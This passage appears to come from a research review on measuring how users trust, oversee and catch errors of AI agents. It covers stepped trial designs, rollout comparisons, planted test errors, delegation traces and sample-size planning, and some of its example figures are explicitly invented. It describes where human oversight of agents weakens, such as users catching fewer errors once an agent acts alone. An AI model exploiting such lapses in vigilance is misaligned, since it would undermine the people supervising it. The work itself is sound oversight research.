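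This works badly if one day's experience changes how she behaves the next, as most theories of trust predict. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) model the problem in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Suppose an AI system's advice raises users' agreement with it by 10 percentage points at first, and by up to 20 more as they get used to it. Someone who always gets advice ends up 30 points higher. But if a coin toss decides whether each decision comes with advice, everyone gets only half the exposure, and under this model a long trial would show a rise of about 20 points. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

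They propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the algorithm's help, some never do, and some gain it and some lose it at staggered times. The table adapts this design to an agent's autonomy, with invented results for the fifth week.

| Group | Errors that users catch in week 5 |
|---|---|
| The agent has always asked first | 20% |
| The agent acts alone for the first time this week | 16% |
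| The agent has acted alone since week 1 | 8% |
| The agent acted alone until last week and now asks first | 14% |

Wang and Baiocchi would call the drop from 20% to 16% the immediate effect and the further drop from 16% to 8% the habituation effect. A trial with only the first and third groups would show the total drop of 12 percentage points, but not that most of it came from users getting used to the agent. The last group shows how much of the drop remains after the autonomy is removed. The percentage of errors its users catch is 6 points lower than for people whose agent always asked, perhaps because they have lost the habit of checking.

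These comparisons suit theories of trust because a loss of control should affect trust at once, whereas trust that depends on the agent's record should take time to change. But the design leaves few people in each group. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing overreliance, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision when past exposure mattered a lot, and about 3,700 when it mattered little. Wang and Baiocchi also assumed an algorithm that gives a single recommendation and never changes, and they note that large language models fit neither assumption.

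### Rollouts and changes of default

When researchers can't assign who gets a system, they can compare people who got it at different times. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) did this for open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool. It compared the change in each project after adoption with the change over the same months in projects that adopted later or never. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between projects and trends that affect them all. It assumes that, without Cursor, the projects would have changed in parallel.

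*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses the same method for agents that submit code themselves. It also records whether each project had previously used an AI code editor. This would matter for trust too, because a team may bring expectations from one tool to the next. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents. It uses engineers who never used the agents to estimate how much work the adopters would have completed without them, based on data from 461 days before the rollout and 115 days after. These studies measured output or code quality, and the people in them largely chose whether to adopt. If an engineer adopts an agent because she has just come to trust it, the assumption of parallel change would fail.

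A change of default is more useful because the company chooses the date. The August 2026 change in Claude Code reached individual and Team plans before Enterprise customers. Suppose individual and Team users reversed 20% of the agent's faulty changes before the switch and 12% after it, while Enterprise users went from 24% to 22% over the same weeks. The rate fell by 8 points in the first group and 2 points in the second, so the estimated effect is a fall of 6 points. If the new default moved 60% of the first group to working without prompts, the effect on those who moved would be a fall of about 10 points (6 ÷ 0.6), provided the announcement did not affect users who did not move.

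That condition may well not hold. Anthropic says it stopped charging these plans for auto mode's extra processing a week before it changed the default, and that it asked some users who had chosen another setting whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode also blocks many dangerous actions, so users gain a safety check when they lose their approval prompts. A rise in trust could be a reasonable response to the safety check. To separate the effects of these two changes, a company would have to give some users the automatic check while keeping their prompts.

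The analysis should include users who had fixed their own setting. They probably have stronger views about prompts than most users, and excluding them from only one group would make the plans less comparable.

### Trust questions at chosen moments

These designs measure trust only if researchers ask users about it. Chiatti and colleagues recommend asking a few brief questions before a task, at fixed checkpoints and after failures that the researchers control. One question that names the task ("How much do you trust the assistant to send this kind of email?") can show whether a user distrusts the agent in general or only for email. Users will report low trust just after failures and high trust just after successes, so the schedule has to be the same for everyone.

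The questions may change what they measure, as some participants in the essay-writing study reported. To reduce this effect, researchers can ask at random moments and leave one group of users unquestioned until the end. If that group checks the agent's work as often as the others do, the questions probably had little effect.

A questionnaire also gives researchers little information about why trust changed. *Generative Confidants* (2026) combined diaries, chat transcripts and interviews to study people who use AI for emotional support. Researchers can use such methods to connect a change in trust to a particular conversation, but participants have to do a lot. Of 61 eligible people, 32 agreed to take part and 24 finished. Everyone was already using AI for support at least once a week, so the study could not track trust from when they first started using it.

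### Planting harmless errors

Planted errors have to be believable. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some of the fake weapons inserted into airport X-rays look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Tests of an email agent have the same problem. If the agent proposes to pay a supplier that the company has never used, a user may refuse because the request is absurd, and her refusal is little evidence of whether she would notice a wrong digit in a real supplier's account number.

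Researchers should therefore plant errors of several kinds and grade them separately. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight defects in an AI system's plan and data analysis. Five were visible in the text, but people could find the other three only by checking a claim against its evidence. For the plan, graders counted a catch only if they could tie it to words the participant had written. This rule avoids giving credit for a vague comment such as "the data may have problems", but it misses people who saw a defect and didn't mention it.

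People can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to judge the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings after 21% of the planted errors, hardly more than the 17% after correct ratings. Revisions alone would have suggested that the experts could barely tell wrong ratings from correct ones. With an agent, it helps to record both whether the user flags a payment and whether she stops it.

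The test errors must be harmless whatever the user does. In a test environment, changing the text of a prompt is enough. In real work, the software must also block the faulty action and carry out the correct one. If the user notices an error after an email seems to have been sent, the software must tell her it was a test before she apologizes to the recipient.

### Recording what users hand over, check and take back

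Chiatti and colleagues propose to replace "accepted" and "rejected" with a fuller record, which they call an *enacted delegation trace*. It has three parts:

- Scope is how much of the task the user hands over, and how important that part is to the result.
- Oversight is what she does to check the work, such as opening the evidence or editing a draft.
- Recovery is whether she notices a problem, interrupts or reverses the agent, and takes back control.

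Suppose one user lets her agent write and send ten emails to suppliers. She opens three of them in the log, compares a price with the original order, and recalls one message within two minutes. Another user has his agent write a single email, then sends it four seconds later. The full traces suggest that she supervised better, although he would look more careful if we measured only the scope of delegation, since he delegated less and pressed "send" himself. The proposal also calls for recording each user's time pressure, how competent they think the AI is, and what is at stake, because people delegate for reasons other than trust.

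Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built or validated the method. Its measure of oversight is its weakest part, because a log can show that a user opened an order but not that she read it, and a user who knows the order by heart doesn't need to open it. Researchers could validate the traces by planting errors and checking whether users who score high on oversight are better at catching them. If they aren't, the score is measuring clicks rather than oversight.

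### A running testbed and a planned experiment

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot meant to measure trust calibration while a person uses it. It keeps one score for the user's trust and another for the system's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1, and subtracts the trustworthiness score from the trust score. When the gap exceeds a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the chatbot displays a warning. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, which produced 144 recorded steps. A hidden human observer planted flaws in some answers and triggered corrections or explanations in others.

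The scores were often misleading. The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general benchmark, while users' initial trust scores averaged 0.658. The chatbot therefore classified all 15 people as trusting it too little before they had asked it anything. Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for law so that the system would react most readily there, but it reacted least often in legal tasks (64% of steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance) because the gaps between the scores were smaller.

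In 16 of 25 cases where the observer made an answer worse, the user's trust score did not change. This could mean that people miss many flaws, but the scores are too indirect to be sure. The trust score measured mostly reliance, because about 85% of the weight in each update came from whether the user accepted the answer. The trustworthiness score depended on what the observer entered, not on an independent check of the answers. Corrections narrowed the gap between the two scores in all six cases of apparent overtrust, but the observer recorded each correction as evidence in the system's favour, which automatically raised its trustworthiness score.

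The timing of updates also caused trouble, because the system updated its trustworthiness score before the user had seen the answer and the user's trust score only afterwards. In one legal session, the recorded trust score was 0.876 and the trustworthiness score was 0.492, the largest gap of the session, because the user had not yet had a chance to react. One step later, her trust score was 0.650. Ding and colleagues make no causal claims, since the observer chose when to intervene and often did so after trust had fallen. They want the next version to detect faults automatically and to randomise the type and timing of its interventions.

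*Agency Over Time* (Sarraf and Iden, 2026) describes a planned experiment that uses random assignment. For four weeks, participants will work on a business consulting task with an AI writing assistant. Either the user or the assistant will start each interaction, and users will have either little or much ability to steer the assistant. Sarraf and Iden predict that people will feel more in control when they start the interaction, and that when the assistant starts it, steering will restore some of that feeling.

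Testing all four combinations can show whether steering matters more when the assistant takes the initiative, which two separate experiments could not. However, the study's stated outcomes are users' sense of agency and their appreciation of the assistant's suggestions. To test a theory of trust, the researchers would also have to ask users about trust and check whether they accept bad suggestions. The assistant only makes suggestions, so the results may not apply to one that sends the finished report to a client.

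### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether the fall in Anthropic's tester experiment, from catching 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to 5% late in it, also happens in real work. They randomly assign people to see planted errors either early or late. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of observations they need in each group is

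n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.17 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ (0.17 − 0.05)² ≈ 103.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. If each person sees one planted error, the study needs 103 people per group.

It is tempting to show each person five errors and recruit 21 people. But a careful person tends to catch several and a careless one to miss several, so five results from one person carry less information than five results from different people. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 (one person's results are no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (they are all the same). The required number of observations rises by a factor of

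1 + (errors per person − 1) × intraclass correlation.

With five errors per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Each group then needs 103 × 2.2 ≈ 227 observations, or 46 people.

| Planted errors per person | People per group | Planted errors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 |
| 5 | 46 | 230 |
| 20 | 35 | 700 |

Increasing the number of errors each user sees from five to twenty reduces the required sample by only 11 people per group, and users who see twenty errors will soon expect them. If a quarter of participants drop out, as in *Generative Confidants*, the researchers would need to recruit 62 people per group to finish with 46.

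The size of the expected fall matters much more. If the fall were half as large, from 17% to 11%, the study would need about 230 people per group with five errors each to detect it. Researchers who have only 46 should not treat a non-significant result as evidence that vigilance stayed the same.

### Practical obstacles

The company behind an agent may update its model during a study. Researchers who run their own agent can sometimes keep to one version. Otherwise, they should run all groups over the same dates, so that an update reaches everyone at once. They can then still compare the groups, although the new model might reduce the effect of autonomy, for example by making fewer mistakes for users to find.

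Planted errors involve deception. Researchers can reduce it by telling participants at the start that some of the agent's actions will be tests, without saying which, and by explaining everything at the end. The warning may make people more careful than usual, so the catch rate is better evidence of differences between groups than of how often ordinary users catch errors. A user's consent does not cover the people she emails. A study of real email should include only messages to people who have agreed to take part, or block every planted message before it reaches anyone.

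Companies control most of the data, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode with a different sample. A company could let outside researchers publish their analysis plan in advance and then run their code on its records. This would protect users' conversations and limit the company's choice of what to report.

Another option is independent testing infrastructure, which would free researchers from relying on developers' logs. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a forum called FRAME that is developing a shared "testing sandbox", where large panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. Participants describe how they used, adapted or abandoned each system, and the forum plans to turn the results into indicators that organisations can compare. But the tasks are not part of participants' own jobs, and sponsoring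 organisations pay for the trials, so it would matter who decides what to publish.

Serious errors are usually too rare for researchers to rely on real ones to measure how often people catch them. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in every 10,000 actions. If 46 people each have it perform 50 actions a day for 20 working days, it will perform 46,000 actions and make about four or five serious errors, too few to estimate a catch rate. Researchers can plant errors instead, but people are worse at finding rare things, so a test with one error in 50 actions will probably overstate how many real errors they would catch. Researchers could plant errors at different rates in two separate groups to see how quickly detection falls as errors become rarer. For dangers too serious to imitate in real work, Schwartz and Waters suggest substitute tasks that create a similar choice without the risk.

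### A complete study plan

The prediction that trust rises with an agent's successes and falls with its failures can conflict with the prediction that autonomy lowers trust unless the user keeps control. When an agent asks before sending an email, users read the draft and notice many mistakes. When it sends the email by itself, they notice fewer. If trust depends only on the failures users notice, they should trust the agent that acts alone at least as much as the one that asks. If losing control matters, they should trust it less, even though they have noticed fewer mistakes.

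A four-week study in several companies could find out which prediction holds. The participants would be office staff who use an email and calendar agent for messages to colleagues who have also agreed to take part. All of them would have the same model and tools, and chance would determine how the agent behaves:

| Version | What the agent does before sending a message or changing a calendar |
|---|---|
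| Asks first | Shows the action and waits for approval |
| Acts alone | Acts immediately and records the action in a log |
| Acts after a delay | Acts without approval, but only after ten minutes in which the user can cancel |

Everyone would agree in advance to use any of the three versions and would learn exactly what theirs does, so surprise should have little effect. Because colleagues talk to one another, everyone on a team would get the same version.

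For the first three weeks, participants would do their normal work and the researchers would plant no mistakes. Twice a week, participants would fill in a short questionnaire about their trust in the agent's email, their trust in its calendar work, and how many mistakes they had noticed. Graders would score a sample of the agent's unedited drafts without knowing which version produced them. The software would record which tasks each participant handed to the agent, checked, and took back.

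The main outcome would be trust, rated on a seven-point scale at the end of week 3. The researchers would decide beforehand that a difference of less than half a point is too small to matter. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, they need 99 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that two equally trusted versions differ by less than half a point. If people work in teams of five and teammates' ratings are slightly alike, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the number rises to 119 per group, or 24 teams. To allow for a quarter of participants leaving, the study should start with 32 teams per group, or 480 people in all. The researchers should keep surveying people who stop using the agent.

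In week 4, after the main trust rating, the software would insert five harmless errors, such as a wrong meeting date, into each person's work. Inserting them earlier could distort the trust ratings by adding failures that the agent had not made. The researchers would count the inserted errors and the correct actions that each person flags. They could then check whether, among people using the same version of the agent, those who reported more trust in week 3 catch fewer errors. Such a link would not prove that trust was the cause.

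The researchers would publish their interpretation of each possible result before the study begins.

| Trust at the end of week 3 | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| As high for "acts alone" as for "asks first", or higher | Supports trust based on noticed successes and failures; counts against the prediction about control |
| At least half a point lower for "acts alone", but about equal for "acts after a delay" and "asks first" | Supports the prediction about control; noticed performance alone can't explain trust |
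| At least half a point lower for both versions that act without approval | People object to the autonomy itself, or do not regard ten minutes to cancel as real control |
| Lower for "acts alone" in week 1, but equal by week 3 | Control matters at first, and a good record then makes up for its loss |

The first row depends on whether users of "acts alone" notice fewer mistakes. If they notice just as many, the study would be a weaker test of both theories, though both could still be partly right. For the second row, researchers would need to check the logs, because a user who never realised she could cancel had no more control than one who couldn't.

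Whatever the result, the researchers should repeat the study with a different agent, such as one that pays invoices, and keep the same half-point margin. People may care much more about being able to stop a payment than about being able to stop an email to a colleague.
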